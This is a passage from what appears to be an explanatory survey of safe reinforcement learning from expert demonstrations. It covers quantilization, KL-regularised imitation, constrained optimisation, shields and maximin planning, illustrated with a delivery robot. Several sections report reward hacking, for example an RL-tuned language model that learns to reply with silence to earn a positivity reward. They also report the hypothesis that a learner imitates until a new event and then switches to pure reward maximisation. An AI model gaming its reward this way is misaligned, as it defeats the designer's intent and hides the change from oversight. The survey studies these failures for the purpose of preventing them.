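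Carey then tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat reinforcement learning agents that had maximised the misleading reward in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on a car-driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the task with a theoretical guarantee. He points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while his were neural networks trained on a sample of demonstrations.

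Drawing $N$ episodes from the baseline and keeping the best is an easier substitute for quantilizing. The learner can select a harmful episode only if one appears among the draws, so the probability of harm rises by at most a factor of $N$. This bound is of little use if the baseline is often unsafe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this kind of selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The unsteered policy committed violations 10.3% of the time, so with 75 candidates the bound exceeds 100%. As the number of candidates grew, the selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Choosing more randomly among the high scorers helped only modestly. Training a network to quantilize directly may be harder still, and a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research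 organisation, calls it an open problem.

### Many steps and many episodes

The factor of $1/q$ applies to whatever the quantilizer ranks. If it ranks single actions with $q=0.5$, each action becomes at most twice as likely, but a harm that takes a particular sequence of 20 actions can become $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely. Ranking whole policies avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for doing so when the number of states is finite and the unknown cost is a penalty added to the reward.

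Even a limit on the risk of harm in each whole episode gives weaker protection over a long deployment. A robot that makes 10,000 deliveries, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, compared with 1% for the expert over the same number of deliveries.

Harms that build up across episodes are worse, as *Explained simply quantilizers* warns with the example of daily stock trading. Suppose a crash follows only if a trader makes the same unusual trade on three separate days, and she makes it on 1% of days, independently. She causes the crash in one in a million three-day periods. If the trade looks most profitable, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes it every day and causes the crash by the third.

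### How close is close enough?

The designer still has to choose $\beta$, $K$ or $q$, and none of them is measured in units of harm. Yang and colleagues can adjust their distance limit during training because they also have a written cost function. Without one, the setting that prevents the harm may also prevent the learner from improving.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty for departing from a mediocre baseline keeps the learner mediocre, while a weaker one lets it exploit errors in the reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this trade-off by penalising divergence from a fixed safe policy, using two measures of divergence and ten training runs. Often, no penalty weight suppressed reward hacking while still allowing the improvements that a learner with the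 true reward would make.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit for language models trained with rewards from an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. If the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped between two accepted answers, the training records would look the same. No correction based on those records, including a penalty for leaving the baseline, can therefore guarantee fewer wrong answers without the risk of losing right ones. The robot has the same difficulty, because if the recordings contained a dry short cut as fast and as common as route A, the penalty formula would raise the probability of both by the same factor. A penalty may still help in practice, but the guarantee requires outside information. Moya and colleagues obtained it by auditing some of the accepted answers, and in their experiments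 wrong answers fell while correct ones rose.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use outside information to set the limit on how far a new policy can move from a trusted safe one. They cap the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the safe policy's, which also bounds the KL divergence. To choose the cap, they run the safe policy and record whether each action violates a constraint. They estimate a candidate policy's risk by weighting each record by how much more or less likely the candidate is to take that action than the safe policy. They start with the tightest cap and loosen it while the estimated risk, plus an allowance for limited data, stays below the user's tolerance.

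The user does not have to write a rule, but someone or something has to recognise violations. The employee might be able to recognise a bad trip when she sees it. Harms too rare to appear in the recordings remain a problem.

### When the baseline is a model of the expert

All the bounds above compare the learner with $\pi_b$. If $\pi_b$ is the expert's true policy, the only danger is that the limit is too loose to prevent the harm in question. Usually, though, $\pi_b$ is a model trained on recordings of the expert, and the learner can stay very close to that model while doing things the expert would never do.

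*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple case in which the expert never takes a certain action but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The model is excellent by the usual standard, because the divergence from the expert to the model is only 0.01 nats. Yet a learner that copies the model exactly, and so has zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the expert.

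Their main argument is about unfamiliar situations. One hypothesis about the employee is that she always keeps to the corridor. Another is that she keeps to the corridor until she first meets a blue carpet, and from then on takes whatever route earns the most reward. If no recording includes a blue carpet, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. A Bayesian model, which weighs every hypothesis by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data, must assign some probability to the second.

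In their formal version, each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program loses half its prior weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose it takes $\Delta$ extra bits to add "after this new event, maximise reward" to a program. The Bayesian model $\xi$ then gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy $\pi^*$ gives it, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\log 2$$

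If the addition takes 20 bits, switching to reward maximisation adds at most 13.9 nats of divergence from the model in total over the rest of the learner's life. Until the new event occurs, the learner can imitate the model without adding any. More demonstrations affect the bound only by making simple events that have never happened harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extremely slowly.

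No computer can run the idealised Bayesian model in the proof, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They used Mixtral, trained only to predict text, to play a student, and trained a second copy by reinforcement learning to play the teacher. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the teacher earned more reward for more positive replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

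Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget at the start to become silent. The base model then predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untuned model to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

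When the conversation was twice as long but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, because the average per token can be small even when one early change is decisive.

They also argue that the teacher had moved further from human behaviour than from the model. A learner that diverges from the model by 10 nats can make an event certain only if the event's probability under the model is at least about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student's remarks with silence, but this is a guess about the training text, which they did not measure. The experiment also does not show a learner waiting for a new event before it switches behaviour. In the peer-reviewed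 version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that commonly used cloned policies become far too certain of their actions in states away from the recordings. This distorts the penalty for departing from the cloned policy. If a steering angle follows a normal distribution, the penalty for a different average angle grows with the inverse square of the cloned policy's standard deviation. When the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the penalty for a difference of 0.1 rises from 0.5 nats to 5,000. The learner then has to match a guess, and the huge penalties make training unstable.

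### Asking for help when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a pessimistic model. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the expert and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the model never overestimates how likely the expert is to take an action. A KL budget measured from the model is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the expert. The model's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner stops and asks for help.

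The guarantee holds with high probability if the designer includes enough hypotheses, and the requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic model for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do something they could not do themselves. Another points out that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps to reach it. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, as they expect that staying close to human behaviour will limit what a superhuman system can achieve.

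In the new building, the delivery robot has to decide whether to take route D. One plausible hypothesis is that the employee always takes the corridor, and another is that she takes the fastest route that isn't wet. The first gives D a probability of zero. If the robot cannot tell whether the new surface counts as wet, it also has to consider a version of the second that treats the surface as dry, which gives B a probability of zero. The pessimistic model then rules out both routes, so the robot has to ask the employee.

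## Adding written constraints, with or without a baseline policy

If the robot asks about route D, the employee may finally mention that she keeps off wet floors. The designer can then write a cost of 1 for each step on a wet floor and choose a threshold. Suppose only one of route A's four steps is wet, and routes B and C are dry. A trip along A then has a cost of 1, and a trip along B or C has a cost of 0. The learning algorithm now has to keep the cost within the threshold while looking for a high return.

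### The Lagrangian method

A popular approach is to turn the constraint into a penalty and let the algorithm adjust the size of the penalty. The algorithm works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price in return of one unit of cost. It alternates between two steps. First it improves the policy as if the reward were $r-\lambda c$. Then it measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier with a learning rate $\alpha$:

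$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

For the delivery robot, route A is worth $6-\lambda$ and route B is worth 4, so the robot switches from A to B once the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 2. With a threshold of 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0, this takes about 20 updates. If the robot makes 100 trips between updates, it crosses the wet floor about 2,000 times before it switches to B. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that this method's guarantees cover only the policy it converges to, not the ones it goes through during training.

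A threshold above zero causes a different problem. If the threshold is 0.1, the best policy takes A on one trip in ten, but the robot strictly prefers A whenever the multiplier is below 2 and B whenever it is above. The multiplier falls by 0.01 after each round on B and rises by 0.09 after each round on A, so the robot cycles between about nine rounds on B and one round entirely on A. The average cost is 0.1, as required, but the cost in each round on A is ten times the limit.

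*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar jump in the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the exact solution is to set the multiplier to zero if the cost is below the limit and to its maximum if the cost is above. Gradual updates avoid the jump, but the multiplier can still oscillate because every change to it changes the policy, which changes the cost. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth response that can begin before the cost reaches the limit.

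With this approach, the designer doesn't have to guess the size of a fixed penalty. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a fixed penalty of 1, it violated this limit heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The right range also varies between tasks. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested penalty multiplier that preserved three quarters of the return was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others.

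The designer still has to choose a starting multiplier and a learning rate, and the results are sensitive to both. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 on their simplest tasks, the agent met the constraint but could lose much of its return.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted the cost to stay near its limit throughout training. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), updates the current policy $\pi_k$ by solving

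$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost. The first constraint uses data collected by the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. This prediction is reliable only for small policy changes, so the second constraint limits the average KL divergence per step. That divergence is measured from the learner's previous policy, so the learner can move any distance from the expert over many updates.

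If the algorithm solves each update exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, the second term is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous at these settings.

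The experiments were more encouraging. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of simulated robot and task that Achiam and colleagues tested. The Lagrangian method, which they gave the same limit on update size, usually met the constraint in the end but often exceeded it during training. With this method, the four-legged robot roughly obeyed its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust.

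CPO can also break the limit, because it solves each update only approximately. If no small step can then satisfy the constraint, it takes a step to reduce the cost, regardless of the reward. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), this recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice. Achiam and colleagues reduced the problem by adding to the cost a safety margin based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

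### Shields

A shield removes actions before the agent can choose them. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues built shields in 2018 from a formal safety rule and an abstract model of the environment, and later work made shields probabilistic. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute, for each action, the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield removes the action if this probability is too low.

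The turn towards route A always leads to the wet floor, so if the designer marks the floor as unsafe, the shield removes that turn before the robot's first trip. The robot does not have to cross the floor 2,000 times to learn the rule. However, someone has to know beforehand where each action can lead. Most shielding methods assume a complete model of the part of the environment that matters for safety.

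This kind of shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken. With a limit of 20%, it allows an action that has a 10% chance of immediate failure and carries no risk afterwards. An agent that takes such an action ten times has a 65% chance of failing at least once.

### When the written cost misses the harm

Suppose the employee never mentions wet floors, and the designer writes the most obvious rule instead, a cost of 1 for each recorded collision. If the trainee's 50 trips along route A include no collisions, the estimated cost of A is zero, so the constraint has no effect and the robot chooses A for its return of 6.

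As with rare slips, 50 trips are too few to reveal rare collisions. More data may not help. If the robot collides with something once in 200 trips on route A, a limit of one collision per 100 trips would allow that route even if the designer knew the true rate. The Lagrangian method, CPO and shields all enforce whatever definition of harm the designer supplies, even if it is wrong.

### SPACE: a baseline and a cost limit together

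The algorithm by Yang and colleagues that combines a baseline with a written cost is called SPACE (safe policy adaptation with constrained exploration). Each round has three steps:

1. Improve the return with an update of limited size, as in CPO but without the cost constraint.
2. Move to the nearest policy whose divergence from the baseline is at most $h$.
3. Move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit $d$.

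The cost step comes last, so it can correct unsafe behaviour that the learner picked up from the baseline. The prediction uses the same approximation as CPO and can be wrong in the same way.

The distance limit $h$ has to adapt because the baseline may break the cost limit. Suppose the baseline is the trainee's policy, which takes route A on 5% of trips, and the designer allows A on at most 1%. With $h=0.01$ nats, the learner can reduce its use of A only to about 2.2%, so no policy satisfies both limits. Step 2 pulls the learner towards the trainee's behaviour, and step 3 pushes it away again. The limits become compatible only when $h$ reaches about 0.025 nats.

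Yang and colleagues therefore start with a small $h$ and increase it whenever the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the previous round. The size of the increase depends on the square of the gap between the current cost and the cost limit. A larger $h$ also helps when the baseline is safe but performs poorly. On one of their tasks, training with an adaptive $h$ produced 2.3 times as much reward as training with a fixed one.

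They tested SPACE on five simulated tasks:

| Task | Reward | Written limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Number of red apples collected |
| Circle | Moving in a wide circle | Staying in an area smaller than the circle |
| Grid | High traffic flow through a road network | Lights stay red for at most 7 seconds in a row |
| Bottleneck | High traffic flow through a merge | Human-driven cars move slowly for at most 10 seconds |
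| Car racing | Covering as much of the track as possible | At most 5 uses of the brakes |

For car racing, the baseline policy came from recordings of a person playing the game. It drove poorly, with a reward of only about 5, but SPACE still learned to drive well while staying within the braking limit. SPACE's policy first moved closer to the baseline and later away from it, which suggests the recordings mattered most at the start.

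Yang and colleagues compared SPACE with CPO and a variant called PCPO, which follows each reward step with a projection onto the cost limit. They ran PCPO alone, and ran both methods with an added term for imitating the baseline. The weight on this term was either fixed (f-CPO and f-PCPO) or meant to fade during training (d-CPO and d-PCPO). They report that SPACE had ten times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average than the state-of-the-art methods they compared it with.

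These averages may overstate the advantage. The imitation weight was 1 in every experiment, so the comparison methods might have done better with tuning. The rule for fading the weight, as printed, raises it to a power between 0 and 1, which leaves a weight of 1 unchanged, so it is unclear how the fading versions worked in practice. Many of the violations were long red lights or extra braking, which are less serious than accidents.

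A more informative experiment tested SPACE with two baselines on the gather and circle tasks. One had almost no cost, and the other earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit. With either baseline, the written cost kept SPACE's final policy within the limit. The unsafe baseline made learning faster at first, while the safe one helped more later.

### Learning from a baseline that ignores safety

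*Safety Correction from Baseline* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) goes further and uses a baseline agent trained only to maximise reward, without regard to safety. A second agent stays as close to the baseline as it can while meeting a written safety requirement, which a Lagrange multiplier enforces.

In one task, a four-legged robot had to run along a path without going too fast or crossing the edges. The first agent broke these rules at almost every one of its 500 steps. The second agent broke them fewer than twice per run on average and needed about 500,000 training steps. CPO and two Lagrangian methods needed 20 times as many training steps and ended with returns between 915 and 944, slightly higher than the second agent's 898.

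In the other task, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target without hitting an obstacle in the way. The baseline pushed the cube along the shortest path, ignoring the obstacle. The corrected policy succeeded about 80% of the time. CPO stayed below 30% after the same amount of training, even though it started from a copy of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment with only three random seeds, but the gap on this task is large.

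An expert who can demonstrate a skill but not explain her rules is more useful here than in pure imitation, because her recordings teach the skill even if they are unsafe. The safety comes from the written cost function. If Zhang and colleagues had left the obstacle out of it, nothing would have trained the second agent to behave differently from the first.

### Comparing each cost with the expert's

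SPACE and CPO both need a numerical threshold. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) uses the baseline's own performance instead. SPIBB improves a baseline only where a fixed dataset gives enough evidence. The paper extends it to data with several signals, such as a reward for reaching the goal and a negative reward for each harm, so that SPIBB's guarantee about return applies to every signal at once.

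The algorithm keeps the soft version's budget for changes to poorly tested actions. It also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's for each signal separately. Within these limits, it maximises a weighted sum of the signals, using weights the user chooses. Badly chosen weights may make the policy less useful, but the guarantee still holds for each signal.

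The designer no longer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but the data must record each harm separately, such as each wet step the delivery robot takes. The trainee's policy takes route A on 5% of trips, for a return of 4.1 and a cost of 0.05. With no margin for error, a new policy must keep that 5%, because using A more often would raise the cost and using it less often would lower the return. A written threshold of 0 would instead have led to route B.

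Satija and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random grids with pits, allowing a failure rate of 10%. Their algorithm stayed below this rate with its tighter budgets. Simply maximising the weighted sum often made one of the signals worse than the baseline, even with a lot of data.

They then used hospital records from 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm had to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. One signal was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other was −10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state. The table shows this second signal as a cost:

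| Policy | Weights | Estimated survival return | Estimated rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary optimisation | Survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | Survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary optimisation | Both equally | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | Both equally | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With equal weights, ordinary optimisation did as well, but Satija and colleagues describe this as a rare case where the weights happened to suit every method. When ordinary optimisation considered survival alone, its estimate of 97.7 was close to the maximum of 100 and hard to believe. Doctors most often gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states. The survival-only policy recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, and more than half of these recommendations were for large doses. Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93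 of the 722.

All the returns are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care. The second signal measures how rare a treatment is. Anyone can compute it from the data without asking a doctor, so it works like the penalties for departing from the expert and is not a medical rule. A rare treatment may be harmful, but it may also be what an unusual patient needs. When Satija and colleagues removed every treatment with fewer than 100 examples from the data, ordinary optimisation achieved an estimated survival return of only 11.3.

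### Shielding safe policy improvement

Galesloot and colleagues, in their May 2026 work, add a shield to SPIBB. The designer lists the unsafe states, the target states and every transition that is possible. The probabilities come from the dataset, with an allowance for limited data. If an action has $N$ recorded uses, the true probability of each outcome should lie within

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

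of its estimate, where $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance of error for that transition. The shield assumes the worst probabilities in these ranges and removes every action whose chance of failure could exceed the limit $\theta$. SPIBB then improves the policy using only the remaining actions. With high probability, every action it can choose meets the risk limit in the real environment, although this is the limit that ignores past risks.

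This allowance for uncertainty helps with the collision rule. Suppose the designer marks collisions as unsafe, lists them as possible on route A, and sets $\delta_T=0.01$ and $\theta=0.2$. After 50 trips along A without a collision, the estimated risk is zero but the worst case is 23%, so the shield blocks the route. It opens the route after a total of 67 such trips. With $\theta=0.01$, opening it would take about 26,500 trips, and even the expert's usual route would not have enough data. The algorithm would then fall back on the actions that come closest to the limit.

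The shield also changes the baseline by dividing the probability of blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. If the designer marks the wet floor as unsafe, the shield splits the trainee's 5% on route A equally between B and C, even though C never appears in the recordings. SPIBB has no data on C, so it leaves C's probability at 2.5%. The robot now avoids the wet floor but sometimes takes C, the slow route outside.

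Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most with small datasets, and with large ones both versions usually reached similar returns. On a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were better on average than a typical run without it, at every dataset size. But the reward in all four benchmarks already penalised unsafe states, so the experiments did not test harms that the reward leaves out.

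### Why write constraints at all?

A designer who can write only some of the rules should still write them. Many dangers are easy to name, such as a robot arm hitting a person or damaging itself, and an incomplete list still protects against everything on it. A building manager can also read "no steps on a wet floor", notice that it leaves out the stairs, and ask for another rule. Finding the missing rule by looking at the weights of a cloned neural network is much harder.

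The designer can also test a written rule against the expert's recordings. If a minimum distance of 20 metres marks a third of a good driver's merges as violations, it is probably too strict. But this test cannot detect rules that are too weak. The collision rule passes on every recording, yet it doesn't capture the reason the employee avoids route A.

Once the designer is satisfied with a rule, a shield can enforce it from the first trip, and anyone can change it without collecting new demonstrations. In the new building, a cost for wet floors allows route D unless the robot recognises the surface as wet. If the designer instead writes a cost for every surface not on an approved list, D stays closed until somebody checks it. Keeping D closed may lose a point on every delivery, but anyone who reads the rule can see that choice and disagree with it.

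## Planning for the worst reward function the expert's behaviour allows

A written rule settles route D only because the designer decides beforehand how to treat unlisted surfaces. Huang and colleagues instead get an answer from the demonstrations, by planning for the worst reward function that could explain the expert's behaviour.

### Which reward functions remain possible

They describe each state by $k$ features between 0 and 1, such as whether the floor is wet, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. The expected return of a policy is then

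$$J_w(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows $\pi$. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return, whatever the weights are.

Since the expert $\pi_E$ is within $\epsilon$ of optimal under the true weights, a set of weights remains possible only if

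$$w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)-\epsilon\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

Each weight must also lie between −1 and 1, and the designer can add any other linear inequalities known to hold. If there are several experts, each one's behaviour in her own environment rules out some weights, and the learner keeps only the weights that remain.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer knows the rewards for deliveries and steps, and knows that corridor and outdoor surfaces don't affect the reward. The weight of a wet step, $w_{\text{wet}}$, is unknown but lies between −10 and 10. (Dividing all the rewards by 10 brings the weights into the required range.) One step of route A is wet, so A returns $6+w_{\text{wet}}$ and B returns 4. If the employee's choice of B is optimal, then $w_{\text{wet}}\le-2$, so the learner can infer, without being told the rule, that a wet step reduces the return by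 at least 2 points.

### Maximin and apprenticeship learning

The maximin policy is the one that maximises $\min_{w} w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ over the remaining weights. Huang and colleagues compare this objective with apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. An apprenticeship learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward. In their example, there are two routes and two candidate rewards:

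| Route | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Worst return | Worst difference from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Other | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

With $\epsilon=25$, both rewards remain possible, because the expert's route is the best under reward 1 and only 20 below the best under reward 2. Maximin picks the other route, which guarantees 90. Apprenticeship learning keeps the expert's route, because switching would lose 10 under reward 1.

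Under every remaining reward function, the expert's policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal in her own environment, so maximin planning can raise the guaranteed return there by at most $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0$, her policy is always a maximin solution. The method is therefore most useful in a new environment, where the learner cannot simply repeat what she did.

### Finding the policy

The learner can't check every inequality because there are infinitely many policies to compare with the expert. Huang and colleagues use a separation oracle, which either accepts a candidate set of weights or returns an inequality that the candidate violates but every set of weights consistent with the expert's behaviour satisfies. The oracle finds the best policy for the candidate weights by solving the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, then compares that policy's return with the expert's. If the gap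 is larger than $\epsilon$, it returns the inequality for that policy.

Suppose the candidate is $w_{\text{wet}}=0$ and $\epsilon=0$. The best route is then A, which has a return of 6, while the expert's route has a return of 4. The oracle rejects the candidate and outputs the constraint $4\ge 6+w_{\text{wet}}$, which rules out every weight above −2.

The ellipsoid method uses these answers to search for the worst weights. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain the solution and queries the oracle at its centre. If the oracle rejects the centre, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid that violates the returned inequality. If the oracle accepts, the method discards the weights less harmful than the centre. It then fits a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. With one unknown weight, the ellipsoid is an interval. To find the worst case for route A, the method starts with the interval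 from −10 to 10 and cuts it to −10 to −2. The oracle accepts the new centre, −6, and the method then converges to −10.

Huang and colleagues prove that this approach finds the exact maximin policy in polynomial time if the learner can solve ordinary problems exactly in polynomial time. The solution may be a random choice among several policies. The exact algorithm is slow in practice because it needs a second oracle to check which feature expectations a policy can achieve, and this oracle runs the ellipsoid method again for every query.

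Their faster algorithm treats the problem as a game between a planner, who chooses policies, and an adversary, who chooses weights from the possible set. It uses a technique called follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round:

1. The planner finds the best policy for the sum of all the adversary's earlier weights, plus a random perturbation.
2. The adversary finds the worst possible weights for the sum of the planner's earlier feature expectations, plus another random perturbation.

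After $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of the planner's $T$ policies at random and follows it. Many other algorithms for such games must keep a separate score for every deterministic policy, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Ten million rounds, or a few hundred

With probability at least $1-2\xi$, the guaranteed return of the resulting policy falls short of the true maximin value by at most

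$$\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With 5 features and $\xi=0.05$, the numerator is about 323. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes $(323/0.1)^2$, or about 10.4 million rounds, and the guarantee can still fail with a probability of up to 10%. The constants in the proof also hold only if no feature expectation exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a feature expectation can reach 20, so the designer would first have to rescale the features.

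For 25 features and an error of 0.1, the formula requires 6.5 billion rounds. In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because apparent convergence doesn't show that the error had reached 0.1.

The bound has to hold for every problem with $k$ features, so it doesn't predict how long a typical problem will take. Halving the error multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by four, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by sixteen.

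A designer can also measure the error directly. The true maximin value is at least the final policy's return under its worst weights, and at most the best return any policy can achieve under the average of the adversary's weights. When these two numbers are close, the algorithm can stop.

### Tests with unseen terrain and a moving cart

For their main test, Huang and colleagues computed an expert policy on a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain. The learner had to reach a goal on a 50-by-50 grid where a fifth type covered 20% of the area. Over 100 runs with $\epsilon=0.5$, the maximin policy avoided the fifth terrain completely and used the other four in roughly the same proportions as the expert.

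With a 10% chance of moving in a random direction, the policy kept further from the unknown terrain. It still ended up there occasionally, but much less often than the comparison policy.

The comparison policy was a weak baseline. It had the correct weights for the four familiar terrains but a random weight between −1 and 0 for the fifth, which a sensible designer would not use. The expert's weights were −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, so half the time the unseen terrain had a higher weight than the worst familiar one. The test shows only that planning with a random guess leads through unknown terrain.

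A fairer comparison would give the unseen terrain the lowest permitted weight. Maximin does the same, because no policy in the small grid can reach the fifth terrain, so the expert's behaviour puts no limit on its weight. For unseen features, maximin's oracles and games therefore give the same result as this simple rule. Maximin is useful mainly for the familiar features, whose weights the demonstrations jointly constrain.

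The other test used cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Huang and colleagues marked a blue zone just left of the centre, which subtracted 2 points per step, and a yellow zone further to the right, which added 2. They withheld both values from the learner. One expert had trained with only the blue zone and the other with only the yellow, and both tended to move right.

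The maximin policy learned from the blue-zone expert alone stayed in a narrow strip between the zones. The policy learned from both experts also moved into the yellow zone, where there was a reward that the first policy had avoided. The guarantees don't fully cover this test because they assume a solver whose error the designer can make as small as necessary, and the test used Q-learning, which doesn't ensure this.

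### Why the robot avoids route D

Suppose one of route D's five steps crosses the new surface, whose weight $w_{\text{new}}$ lies between −10 and 10. Route D then returns $5+w_{\text{new}}$. The old building has no such surface, so the employee's trips there can't narrow this range. In the worst case D returns −5, while B returns 4, so the robot takes B.

This result depends on the lower limit of −10, which the designer chose and the expert has no influence on. If touching the new surface could lower the return by at most half a point, D would return at least 4.5, and the robot would choose it. With no lower limit, any chance of touching the surface would make a policy's worst case infinitely bad.

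The price is that the robot also avoids harmless surfaces, and it never finds out that they are harmless, because it never goes there.

Watching the employee in the new building may not help much either. Suppose she takes D every time. If her choice is optimal, then $w_{\text{new}}\ge-1$, and D's worst case rises to 4, which only ties with B. If the designer sets $\epsilon=1$ in case she makes mistakes, the bound loosens to $w_{\text{new}}\ge-2$ and D's worst case is 3, below B's 4, so the robot stays on B.

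Missing features cause the opposite problem. If the robot's features count only deliveries and steps, it can't tell a wet floor from a dry one, so the employee's choice of B looks like a 2-point mistake. With $\epsilon$ below 2, no weights can explain her behaviour, so the designer can at least tell that something is missing. But if the designer raises $\epsilon$ to 2 to make the problem solvable, he or she loses this sign and the robot takes A. In the new building, the robot would take D, because D would look like a shorter corridor.

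### Inverse reward design

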